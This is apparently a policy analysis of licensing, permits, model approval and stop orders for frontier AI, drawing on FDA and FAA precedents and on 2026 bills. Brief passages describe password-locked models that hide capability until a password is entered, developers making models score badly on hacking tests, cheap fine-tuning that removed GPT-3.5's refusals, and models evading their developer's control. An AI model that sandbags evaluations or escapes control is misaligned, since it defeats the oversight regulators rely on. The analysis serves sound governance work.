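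Supporters can also argue that release approval gives a regulator influence over the earlier stages. The FDA examines how a company ran its trials and made its drug, and can refuse an application if the records are unreliable. An AI regulator could likewise ask for a log of every security breach and incident during training, and refuse a model whose developer hadn't kept one. A company that hoped to sell its model would then have a reason to be careful from the start of training, though a company that kept its model for internal use would not have that reason.

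## Regimes that require several permissions

Drug and aviation regulators usually require more than one permission. A company needs permission to test a drug on people and, years later, permission to sell it. An aircraft maker needs separate certificates for its design, its production and each finished aircraft. Select agent registration mainly licenses a laboratory, but restricted experiments still need separate approval. Officials see different evidence at each stage, so they can catch problems at one stage that they would miss at another.

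### Permission to test a drug on people

The company with the migraine pill had to file an investigational new drug application before it could try the pill on volunteers. The application contained the results of its animal studies, details of how it made the pill and a plan for the first trial. The FDA then had 30 days to object. It can put a trial on "clinical hold" if volunteers would face an unreasonable risk, or if the company hasn't supplied enough information to judge the risk. If the 30 days pass without a hold, the trial can start, provided an ethics committee has approved it.

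If the FDA does nothing, a company can start a trial but can't sell a drug. This difference makes sense for drugs, because a first trial might involve 50 volunteers who have agreed to the risk, while an approved drug may reach millions of people. It makes less sense for AI training, because a thief who copied a model during training could endanger millions of people who haven't agreed to the risk.

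The FDA also inspects factories, though it doesn't issue a separate factory license for ordinary drugs. Manufacturers register their plants, and the FDA can refuse to approve a drug if the plant can't make it reliably. Vaccines and other biological products once needed separate licenses for the product and the plant, but the FDA and Congress merged them in the 1990s. The merger reduced companies' paperwork, but the FDA kept inspecting their plants as closely as before.

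Inspectors can find dangers that a drug's trials won't reveal. In 2008 American patients began having severe and sometimes fatal reactions to heparin, a blood thinner that doctors had used for decades. The raw ingredient, from China, contained a cheap contaminant. The FDA hadn't inspected the plant that supplied the ingredient, because officials had confused it with another plant with a similar name. But inspecting a factory won't reveal that a drug made there damages the liver. Trials might, but only the permission required before they begin protects the volunteers who take part.

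### Designs, factories and individual aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separates its permissions more neatly. Its rules, as published on eCFR, distinguish design approvals, production approvals and airworthiness certificates.

A type certificate approves an aircraft design after the manufacturer has tested prototypes on the ground and in flight. A production certificate, according to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, allows a company to manufacture duplicates of an approved design. Officials audit the company's quality system before they grant one. An airworthiness certificate covers a single aircraft and stays valid only while the aircraft matches its approved design, is fit to fly and gets the required maintenance.

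These certificates build on one another. Training material from ARSA (2025), a trade association for aircraft repair companies, quotes a rule under which a company with a type certificate can obtain the other two. Once it has a production certificate, it can get an airworthiness certificate for each new aircraft "without further showing", so nobody has to repeat the wing tests on every plane. But if officials approve a bad design, even a well-run factory will build planes with the same flaw.

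A factory can also build a sound design badly. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737-9 minutes after takeoff. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's workers had opened the panel during a repair and closed it without putting four bolts back. The FAA had issued the plane's airworthiness certificate itself, because it had taken that job back from Boeing in 2019. Interior trim covered the spots where the bolts were missing, so an official inspecting the finished plane could hardly have noticed. An auditor who checked how the factory recorded repairs would have had a better chance of finding the problem, because nobody had recorded the panel's removal.

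### What certification missed in the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The main fault lay in the design, which the FAA had approved.

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. To compete with Airbus's A320neo, Boeing later fitted larger engines to the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The FAA granted an amended type certificate for the resulting 737 MAX in March 2017. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the MAX was the 12th derivative of the original. When officials review a derivative, they concentrate on what has changed, and the unchanged parts can sometimes meet older standards.

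The new engines sat higher than the old ones and changed how the plane handled. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down in certain conditions. ASIS International explains that faulty sensors triggered MCAS in both crashes, and it forced the nose down while the pilots tried to bring it up. Each plane had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS relied on one at a time, so a single bad reading could set it off. MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it.

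During development Boeing gave MCAS much more power over the tail than its early safety analysis had assumed, and some FAA officials didn't learn of the change. Boeing also assumed that pilots would react correctly within seconds, although one of its test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so most pilots didn't know it existed.

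Boeing's own employees did much of the checking on the 737 MAX. Under Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets a manufacturer appoint staff to do certification work for the agency, such as reviewing test results and finding that a part complies with the rules. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, and Boeing's engineers know Boeing's planes best. But Boeing paid them, and its managers wanted to finish on time. The FAA delegated most of the MAX's certification plans, eventually including the work on MCAS. The FAA also sometimes overruled its technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.

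Official investigators disagreed about how much the regulatory system was to blame. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the harshest report. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), the report blamed production pressure, faulty assumptions, a culture of concealment, conflicts of interest among the employees doing the FAA's work, and Boeing's influence over its regulator. Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the certification complied with the rules. The committee answered that if a compliant airplane could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system was "fundamentally flawed".

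An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. But a committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that the certification system was effective overall, and that certifying the MAX as an entirely new design wouldn't have made it safer. The second finding is plausible, since a longer review could still have relied on Boeing's assumptions about pilots.

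Indonesian investigators also found that a Florida repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor on the first plane that crashed, and that the airline had kept the plane in service after the previous flight's crew struggled with the same fault. So that aircraft wasn't fit to fly, and its design gave the pilots little chance of coping with the defect. Better maintenance might have prevented that crash, but MCAS would still have depended on a single sensor in every other MAX.

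Multiple reviews are much less useful if they repeat the same mistake. If each of three reviews misses 10 percent of dangerous designs and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1 percent get past all three. But as many as 10 percent may get through if all the reviewers rely on the same mistaken analysis from the manufacturer.

### An aviation-style process for AI

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) adapts the FAA's process to frontier AI. Salvador, then an undergraduate at Harvard, imagines a Federal AI Administration that oversees a model from the first plans to its use by customers. He recommends the FAA as an example partly because American commercial aviation had seen only two deaths since 2010. That figure excludes the deaths in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes because the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian, but the FAA had certified the plane's design.

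| Stage | What the company files | Who decides | Object of authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | An estimate of training computation | The agency | None, but projects above 10^26 operations enter the process |
| Before training | A training authorization application | The agency, through a project board | The training run, at named data centers |
| During training | Checkpoint results and a plan for testing | The board, which can pause the run | No new permission, but the two sides agree on what the model must prove |
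| After training | Test results and arguments from them | The board | The finished model, in a stated setting |
| After deployment | Incident reports and notices of further training | The agency | No new permission, but the agency can suspend or revoke approval |

The threshold in *Certified Safe* is 10^26 operations, counting pretraining and later fine-tuning. Officials could make exceptions, for example for a slightly smaller run with an unusual design, but most projects below the threshold would face none of the later stages.

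A company above the threshold must file evidence of its precautions and a forecast for each checkpoint, with a margin of error. It must also describe the model's design and data, give a schedule for each phase of training and say where it intends to deploy the model. The project board of agency officials and independent machine learning experts checks the application. If the board is satisfied, the company receives a permit for that training run.

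Salvador doesn't say how dangerous a predicted model would have to be for the agency to refuse a permit. He implies that officials would reject some forecasts, but in his scheme the permit depends mainly on whether they can verify the forecast and the precautions. A company that accurately predicted a very dangerous model, and guarded it well, might therefore get its permit.

Once training starts, inspectors check that the company is following the permit. If a checkpoint performs outside the predicted range, the company has to revise its forecast and may have to tighten security. The board could pause the run in an extreme case, such as a model that matched the best in the world a third of the way through training. Companies would have good reason to forecast carefully, because too high a forecast would commit them to expensive precautions and too low a one could interrupt the run.

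Meanwhile the two sides settle what the company will have to prove about the finished model. The agency takes the lead on a list of requirements, called the certification basis, and the company plans the tests. The FAA's requirements can be very precise. For example, a twin-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent once it reaches 400 feet on takeoff. The FAA adds special conditions for unusual features, and the Airbus A380 had 32 such conditions. An AI agency might similarly set a maximum rate of harmful answers on a benchmark, then add a condition if checkpoints showed that the model could use the internet unaided.

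Companies may also bargain over such a list. Salvador notes that Boeing persuaded the FAA in 2014 to exempt the MAX from one of the agency's requirements.

After training, the company runs the tests and argues from the results that the model meets each requirement. Officials get full access to the model and repeat a sample of the tests, preferably without telling the company which ones. If they aren't convinced, the company can offer more evidence, ask for approval in a more limited setting, or change the model, which would mean redoing many of the tests. Finally, the board considers whether the model is safe as a whole, because a model might meet every requirement separately and still be dangerous.

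An approved model comes with a deployment card that sets out the lawful conditions of use, and any other deployment is illegal. This covers internal use too, so the company can't skip the final review by keeping the model in-house. After deployment, the company must keep testing the model as new techniques appear and report harmful incidents and near misses. It doesn't have to renew its approval regularly, but the agency can inspect its sites and fine it.

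### Certified data centers

Salvador would also have the agency certify the data centers used to train or store a model. Officials could assess a site for each project, or approve it in advance for models up to a certain security level. Similar requirements would apply wherever the company kept employees' access credentials or the code for using the model.

This permit covers a facility, an idea Salvador borrows from the FAA's production certificates. The comparison is loose because a factory can build a faulty copy of a well-designed plane, while copies of a model's weights should be identical. Certifying a data center is mainly useful against theft, though officials would also know where to look for a model that was supposed to be idle.

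Microsoft's *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, published in May 2023, proposed licenses both for highly capable models and for the data centers that run them. Developers would notify the regulator of large training runs, test their models before release and deploy them only in licensed data centers. Data center operators would have to meet security standards and check who their customers were, as banks do. If an AI system controlled something like a power grid, the data center would provide a second way to shut down the AI system.

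Under Microsoft's plan, a developer that rented its computing couldn't easily run an unlicensed model, because the data center's operator would risk its own license by hosting it. The plan is less useful when the developer owns the data center. Microsoft also had an obvious interest in the idea, since it rents out data centers and could afford a license.

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a lighter framework. Sellers of large amounts of AI hardware would report their sales, and developers would notify officials of frontier training runs. Only the release of a finished model would need a license.

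### Whether more gates help

Salvador names five major challenges for his scheme. Companies might deploy models without approval. Officials might be unable to write a complete list of requirements, or to find tests that reliably show whether a model meets them. The compute threshold might let dangerous models through, and the process might slow American developers too much.

Requiring several permissions helps most in detecting secret deployment. An agency that only approved releases might not know that a finished model existed, while one that had also authorized the training would know when the run ended and where the weights were, and could ask what the company was doing with them. It still couldn't be sure that engineers weren't using a secret copy. A company might also show officials one model and deploy another. Researchers have made "password-locked" models that imitate a weaker model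 until somebody enters the password.

Salvador therefore wants strong protection for whistleblowers. Volkswagen sold 11 million cars with devices that cheated emissions tests, and admitted it only after an employee defied his supervisors and told regulators in 2015. Salvador also thinks AI companies would rarely risk cheating, because they need approval for a new model every year or two and a distrustful regulator could make the next approval much harder to get. Boeing depends less on frequent approval of new designs, which he suggests may explain its behavior over the MAX. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion over a charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. An AI company that believed it was about to build an immensely valuable model might also risk cheating.

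A regime that requires more permissions needs more criteria. The FAA has thousands of conditions for large airplanes, many of them informed by past accidents. AI officials would have much less experience to draw on, and they would need standards for starting a training run as well as for releasing a model. Salvador's process at least lets them add requirements as they learn what the model can do, which is easier than foreseeing every requirement before training.

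The reviews during and after training would also share a weakness, because both depend heavily on capability tests. Tests that miss a dangerous skill at a checkpoint may miss it again in the finished model. Salvador expects the agency to build a collection of private tests, which would make its final review more independent.

But he also suggests that an agency short of experts could pass much of the work to applicants and use automated tests from trusted developers. Such an agency would be strongly tempted to do so. He reports that only about 5 percent of people with AI doctorates worked in government, while the FAA's certification service employed more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists. Even with that staff, the FAA delegated most of the MAX's certification plans to Boeing. An AI agency that relied on developers' tests for every permission would repeat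 the arrangement that allowed MCAS to pass certification.

Requiring more permissions does not fix the weaknesses of a compute threshold, because a project below the threshold needs none of them. Salvador cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations would need 1.25 × 10^25 two years later. He also cites a projection that training a model as capable as one at the threshold would cost $1 million by 2028, down from over $150 million in 2024.

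He suggests tiers. In the lowest, developers would only have to report. The later gates could also have their own triggers. For instance, any model above a low compute threshold might have to be tested for hacking ability, and a high score would bring it into the approval process before deployment. Developers would have a reason to make their models score badly, so officials would have to run the test themselves.

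Delay is the clearest drawback of requiring more permissions. Salvador tries to limit it by planning the final tests while the model is still training. He also expects the agency to speed up with practice, as the FDA did. Its median review time for new drugs fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. But he concedes that it may be hard to keep the delay acceptable without weakening the review. He thinks no lead in the industry lasts longer than a year. If the reviews before training and before release each delayed a company by two months, the company would lose a third of that year.

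The agency could save some of this time by certifying data centers in advance, so that companies wouldn't have to wait for a new security review before every run. It could also drop an approval requirement but keep the associated inspections, as the FDA did when it stopped issuing separate establishment licenses for vaccines. It could reasonably start by dropping the forecast required before training, because officials can check a company's security without it and will have better evidence of the model's abilities once they can test a checkpoint.

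## Changes after approval and the pace of new models

A certified aircraft must continue to match its approved design, but an AI developer might change a model within days of releasing it. The developer could train the model further, adjust its safeguards, connect new tools or increase the computation it uses for each question. Customers might also train it for their own purposes. A pre-approval law must specify which of these changes need new permission, and that choice largely determines how many decisions officials have to make.

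Current bills use rather vague terms. MeriTalk reports that the American AI Security Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access again before deploying a covered model after "substantial modifications". The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft from June 2026, uses the same term but imposes a milder duty. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a developer would have to publish a transparency report when it deployed a new frontier model or one with a "substantial modification". A large developer would also have 30 days to publish any "material modification" of its framework for managing catastrophic risks.

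*GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, shows that the draft defines the two terms separately. A pre-approval law could use the same distinction. Officials would have a reason to review a company's license if it changed how it manages risk, and a model's approval if the company changed that model.

### What each change would reopen

The details would depend on the wording of the law, but these are the likely defaults.

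| Change | License | Training permit | Model approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training by the developer | Stays in force, unless the work falls outside the license | New permit if the run is large enough | Reopens if the change is material |
| Altered safeguards | Stays in force, unless the license requires those safeguards | Usually unaffected | Reopens if the safeguards get weaker |
| Added tools | Stays in force | Unaffected, because training is over | Reopens if the approval limits the tools |
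| More computation at use | Stays in force | Unaffected | Reopens if the approval sets a limit |
| Fine-tuning by others | Stays in force, though the outsider may need a license | New permit only for a very large run | Depends on whether the result counts as a new model |

Suppose officials approve a model and the developer then gives it another month of reinforcement learning in programming. Somebody has to test the retrained model to find out whether the change was material. If the law required fresh approval only when the model's score on an official hacking test rose by more than five points from one release to the next, a developer could release five updates that each added four points, raising the score by 20 points without another review. Officials should therefore compare each version with the last one they approved.

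Developers can change what a model will do without changing its weights. If a company switched off a filter that blocked questions about hacking, an inspector who compared the weights with the approved copy would find no difference, so the approval has to cover the filter too. But a company that discovers a jailbreak shouldn't have to wait 30 days to block it. Drug law makes a similar distinction. A company can strengthen a warning on a label as soon as it notifies the FDA, but it generally needs approval to weaken one.

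New tools can matter just as much. A chatbot can explain how to attack a computer network, while the same model with access to a command line may be able to carry out the attack. When the White House announced its voluntary 30-day reviews, Diana Kelley, the chief information security officer of Noma Security, pointed out in SC Media's *Trump executive order on AI calls for voluntary 30-day review period* that risks change after release, especially when companies connect models to agents, business data or critical infrastructure. An approval could list the permitted tools, perhaps on something like the deployment card in *Certified Safe*. But customers connect many tools themselves, and the developer may not know about all of them.

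Additional computation during use is even harder to notice, because neither the model nor its tools need to change. Suppose a model breaks into a certain kind of network in 10 percent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, someone who can afford 20 has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. As computing gets cheaper, more customers can afford that many. Officials could test the model with a generous computing budget and require the developer to apply again before offering customers more than that.

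A pre-approval regime has to specify who should apply when an outsider fine-tunes a model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's general-purpose model counts as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training computation. This threshold exempts ordinary customers, but dangerous fine-tuning can be cheap. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful examples for less than 20 cents, and the model then complied with many harmful requests it would otherwise have refused.

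A regulator can't hold a hearing every time a customer fine-tunes a model, which can cost just 20 cents. Before approving a model, the regulator could instead fine-tune it and base the decision partly on how dangerous the result is. If the model's weights will be published, this is the only realistic time to consider the danger from fine-tuning.

### The FDA's attempt to certify software developers

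The FDA faced a similar problem with medical software. Congress set up its system for regulating medical devices in 1976, long before a company could update a diagnostic app every few weeks. In July 2017 the agency began a pilot program to test whether it could assess software developers instead of concentrating on each product. A company with good systems for designing, testing and maintaining its software would become "precertified". According to the FDA's announcement of the participants that September, a precertified company could submit less information about each new product and, in some cases, might not need a premarket review.

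More than 100 companies were interested in the pilot. The FDA chose Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. It stopped at nine because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it puts identical reporting requirements on 10 or more people or companies.

FDA officials made two-day visits to the participants (Mezher, *Companies Reflect on First Steps in Digital Health Pre-Cert Program*, 2018). They then developed "excellence appraisals" covering 12 areas, including leadership, risk management, testing and the control of outsourced work. At first, the trial appraisals were site visits of three to four days. By 2020, officials were testing a remote version, partly because of COVID-19, and thought it could replace these visits (FDA, *Developing the Software Precertification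 Program*, 2020).

Officials also collected 250 measures that might show how well a developer works, such as complaints, software defects and withdrawn updates. They had more trouble finding measures of whether a product improved patients' health. A company could fix bugs quickly and still sell an app that didn't help patients.

The FDA then tested whether an appraisal could replace part of the product review. Staff returned to software applications they had already decided and substituted a summary of the developer's appraisal for some of the usual documents. Reviewers could work with either a short statement that the company was precertified or a detailed report. Medium-length summaries created more questions than they resolved, especially for reviewers who hadn't seen an appraisal.

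In another set of tests, volunteers submitted new products through the De Novo pathway, which is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices. The FDA compared its ordinary review of each product with a review of a mock application that drew on the appraisal. The mock review did not affect whether the product could be sold. By 2020 the agency had found that different reviewers needed different additional information about a product to reach a comparable result.

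### Why the FDA ended the pilot

The FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), concluded that the approach was "not practical to implement under our current statutory and regulatory authorities". According to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot*, at least one expert had warned the agency early on that it lacked the legal authority for the program.

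The De Novo pathway caused part of the trouble. With only nine participants, few products were suitable for it. A De Novo decision also creates a category for later devices of the same kind. If the FDA had written special requirements for a precertified company's product, they would have applied to equivalent products from companies it had never appraised. The agency also couldn't demand information beyond what existing law required. The companies volunteered a lot of additional information, but it was hard to compare.

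Congress could solve these problems with a new law. But the FDA also found that organizational appraisals couldn't replace separate reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. It considered those reviews particularly valuable for higher-risk and novel devices. Even for low-risk devices, it needed to do more work to identify any that were safe to sell based on an appraisal alone.

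The appraisals were still useful because some information, such as how a company tests its code, applies to all its products. The FDA suggested that a future system could assess that information once and focus each product's review on the rest. An AI regulator could likewise check a developer's security and testing procedures when it granted a license. But the FDA's findings suggest that officials would still need to test each frontier model for dangerous abilities, because these models are novel and potentially high-risk.

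The pilot is only moderate evidence about AI licensing. Its participants were volunteers, and its tests compared product reviews rather than following patients to find out whether precertified companies made safer products. The early appraisals also lacked fixed criteria, and the FDA admitted that their results were not specific enough to support regulatory decisions. An AI agency that began licensing companies before it knew what to look for would probably have the same problem.

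### Approving a range of changes in advance

In December 2022, three months after the FDA's report, Congress explicitly authorized predetermined change control plans, a narrower measure, rather than creating a precertification system. These plans let a company ask the FDA to approve certain later changes along with the device itself. McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that without a plan, manufacturers may need a new marketing submission each time they significantly modify a device.

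The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) says a plan should describe the changes a company wants to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and their likely effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without another submission.

Suppose a company sells AI software for detecting signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software every three months with scans from additional hospitals. The company would test each new version on 5,000 scans that it never used for training, and release the version only if it detected at least 95 percent of the strokes without raising more false alarms than before. If the company wanted the software to detect tumors as well, it would have to apply again.

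Under precertification, the FDA would have relied on its confidence in a company, even for products the company might not have thought of yet. A change plan covers a product officials have already reviewed and changes they can read about in advance, and it gives them a test result to check afterward.

A similar plan for a frontier model could let the developer fix bugs, strengthen safeguards and train the model in more languages. The model's scores on official hacking and biology tests would have to stay below agreed limits, and any new tool that let it act without supervision would need separate approval.

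Such a plan would work less well for general-purpose models than for the stroke software, which has one job that the company can test directly. Training a general-purpose model to write better code may also make it better at finding security flaws, and developers can't set a limit in the plan for an ability that nobody has thought to test. Developers also invent new training methods so often that many of their changes would fall outside a plan written a year earlier. Still, a plan could cover many routine updates and leave officials more time for the others.

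### Counting the decisions

The number of decisions officials must make depends heavily on what the regime authorizes. If N developers hold licenses that last T years, officials decide roughly N/T renewals a year. Permits require one decision for each covered training run, while model approval requires one for each covered release and another for each material change.

This hypothetical example has eight developers with three-year licenses. Each developer carries out six covered training runs and releases four covered models a year, and makes three material changes to each model. A full-time reviewer works 200 days a year. All the figures, including the time for each decision, are assumptions.

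| Decision | Number a year | Reviewer-days for each | Full-time reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| License renewal | 2.7 | 400 | 5 |
| Training permit | 48 | 60 | 14 |
| Approval of a new model | 32 | 100 | 16 |
| Approval of a material change | 96 | 20 | 10 |

Model approval would need about 26 reviewers, roughly five times as many as licensing. Most of its decisions would concern changes to already approved models. If each decision took 30 days, officials would have 10 or 11 cases open on an average day.

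The formula for licensing understates the work involved because it leaves out amendments. Laboratories with select agent certificates averaged about four reviewed amendments each in 2024. At that rate the eight AI developers would file 32 amendments a year, so officials would make about 35 decisions instead of three. Inspections between renewals would take more time.

The number of permits is also very uncertain. Belfield's 2024 estimate of one or two frontier runs a year per company would mean 8 to 16 permits instead of 48. *Certified Safe* says there are few models because few companies can afford to train them, and counts this as an advantage of approval regulation. There are still few such companies, but each may now release several models a year.

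### Four releases from one company

Anthropic's recent releases show how quickly reviews could pile up. Take July 24, 2026, as the release date of Claude Opus 5, September 1 for Claude Fable 5.1, September 22 for Claude Opus 5.5 and September 28 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Suppose a law covered all four models and Anthropic submitted each for a 30-day review on its release date.

If the day of submission counts, the first review would run from July 24 to August 22 and overlap with none of the others. The second would run from September 1 to 30, the third from September 22 to October 21, and the fourth from September 28 to October 27. Officials would therefore have two reviews open from September 22, three from September 28 to 30, and two again until October 21.

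The three-way overlap would disappear if Anthropic had submitted Sonnet 5.5 three days later. The length of the review matters much more. The table compares a 30-day review with the 14 and 90 days that companies and officials discussed for the White House reviews, and with the American AI Security Act's 60-day maximum.

| Length of each review | Most Anthropic reviews open at once | Days at that peak |
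|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 | 8 |
| 30 days | 3 | 3 |
| 60 days | 3 | 33 |
| 90 days | 4 | 24 |

These figures cover one company, and its competitors would be submitting models at the same time. An agency with just enough staff for an average month would fall behind in a month like September.

Under the 30-day assumption, the public would have waited until at least October 22 for Opus 5.5. Such delays would also affect businesses that build products on these models. The White House reviews are voluntary, but TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026) still identifies their effect on release cycles and vendors' plans as the key issue for corporate technology managers.

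Anthropic could avoid much of the delay by submitting each model a month before its planned release. But it would then have to stop changing the model during that month, or customers would receive a different version from the one officials approved. Developers often make their last safety adjustments shortly before release, so a long freeze could prevent useful changes as well as dangerous ones.

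### Less delay or more knowledge

A regulator that made only three licensing decisions a year would cause little delay but might know almost nothing about a particular model. If it had to approve every material change, it would know far more, but developers would spend much more time waiting. Entity-based regulation depends on officials being able to learn enough by watching the company. The FDA's experience suggests that they can learn a good deal about a company's procedures this way, but not enough to judge its riskiest products.

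More staff would reduce the delay, but a regulator may have trouble finding them. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, assume that regulators have limited expertise and limited access to information, and urge governments to build their capacity quickly. They also think officials are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed safety rules. This favors licenses, at least at first, because a new agency could ask a company to defend its practices before the agency had good tests of its own.

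An agency would probably find it harder to recruit reviewers than to pay for them. If each reviewer cost $500,000 a year, including computing, the 26 reviewers in the hypothetical would cost $13 million. The Great American AI Act draft would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 through 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money, and CAISI would also have to pay for standards work and other duties. The agency would need to find 26 people who could test frontier models and were willing to turn down an AI company's salary.

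Experience might also make reviews faster. Klaas Meinke, head of AI at the security company Hadrian, told SC Media that 30 days is enough because reviewers would be assessing known categories of risk, such as bioweapons and hacking. He expects the evaluations to be fairly straightforward once a framework exists. That may be right for an update that makes a model slightly better at familiar tasks, but it is less convincing for a model with an ability that previous tests weren't designed to measure.

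### Faster review for minor changes

A regulator can save time by giving minor changes less scrutiny, as the FDA does when a drug company changes how it makes an approved drug. Major changes need approval in advance. For many moderate changes, the company notifies the FDA and can distribute the drug after 30 days unless the agency objects, and for some it doesn't have to wait. The company reports minor changes once a year.

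An AI regulator could use similar categories. A developer might report bug fixes afterward and tighten safeguards as soon as it had notified officials. It might wait a week for permission to add a low-risk tool, but go through a full review before giving the model much more training or removing a safeguard against hacking. In the hypothetical, suppose 72 of the 96 material changes needed only notification and two days of checking each, while the other 24 still took 20 days each. The work would fall from 1,920 reviewer-days to 624, which would take three reviewers instead of ten.

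However, developers would have to classify their own changes, and they would save weeks by calling a major change minor. The regulator could retest a random sample of the changes labeled minor, and if a company had misclassified one, require full review of all its changes for a year. The regulator would also need the power to suspend updates already in use, since updates requiring only notification would reach customers before anyone checked them.

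## Powers to block a model without prior approval

An order suspending an update that customers already use is a stop order. A government could also rely on stop orders for entire models instead of requiring approval.

Suppose a company wants to release a model on June 1. Officials have tested it but can't tell whether it could help someone sabotage a power grid. If the law requires approval and puts the burden of proof on the developer, the company has to wait. If the law allows only stop orders, the company can release the model because officials haven't shown that it is dangerous.

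If an approval agency loses half its staff, companies wait longer for approval and have a reason to lobby for a bigger agency. An agency that issues stop orders would issue fewer of them after the same cut, and companies would have no reason to complain.

An applicant for approval has to give officials enough evidence to persuade them. Officials who can block a model without a prior approval process must instead learn about it from mandatory reports, auditors, whistleblowers or the news. They can act at any time, including halfway through training or a year after release, but an order issued after the developer has published the weights can't recall the copies.

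### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model, so the power would reach training runs and models the company never sells. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the developer's revenue. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026.

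The secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve one of three things:

- help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft that the model commits without meaningful human oversight
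- a model that evades the control of its developer or user

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so a risk can qualify even if the disaster itself isn't close. On a literal reading, a model that could help somebody make a nerve agent presents that risk as soon as someone who might misuse it could get access, even if nobody is planning an attack. A court might read "imminent" more strictly.

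The secretary could issue a provisional order based only on a preliminary determination, and it would take effect when officials served it on the company. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the secretary could skip both if the danger were too urgent. A provisional order would last 45 days at most. A final order would require a written finding with facts and reasons. It would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it any number of times by making a new finding for each renewal. A company could therefore be under orders for about 135 days before the first renewal. If the secretary did not renew the order, it would lapse and the company could resume.

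The company would have 10 days to request a hearing on a provisional order, and the secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide. At the hearing, the secretary would have to prove that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but would also decide whether the evidence is adequate. Except on constitutional claims, no court could review the order until it became final. The company could then sue in the federal district court in Washington, where it would have to show that the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

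Under the FRONTIER Act, an order could also be partial. The secretary could cut off the general public and leave banks with access, or restrict a model only while it lacked a particular safeguard. The order would normally extend to fine-tuned versions and to later models trained substantially on the original's outputs, which would stop a company from evading the order by making a slightly different model. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

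The emergency order is the biggest change from the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June. That draft already used the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). But the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists only fines and injunctions for violations of the draft's safety rules. Auditors who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had to refer it to the attorney general, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If a developer had followed every rule and still built a dangerous model, the attorney general would have had no violation to take to court. The July bill solves this by basing the order on the danger rather than on a violation.

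### Rival proposals in the United States

Another bill introduced on the same day would give the Department of Homeland Security a power similar to the secretary's emergency authority, and two later drafts also include some power to block a model. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, is therefore not quite right to call the secretary's authority "unique".

| Proposal | What the government could stop | Required finding | Who decides |
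|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Development, deployment or internal use | Imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in property damage | The secretary of commerce |
| Anthropic's draft | Release or use | Imminent risk with the same figures, from a shorter list of causes | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Senate draft | Release | That the model is unsafe, with the details still under negotiation | The government, subject to a challenge in court |
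| AI Kill Switch Act | Operation of a system offered to others | A serious incident outside structured testing | The Department of Homeland Security |

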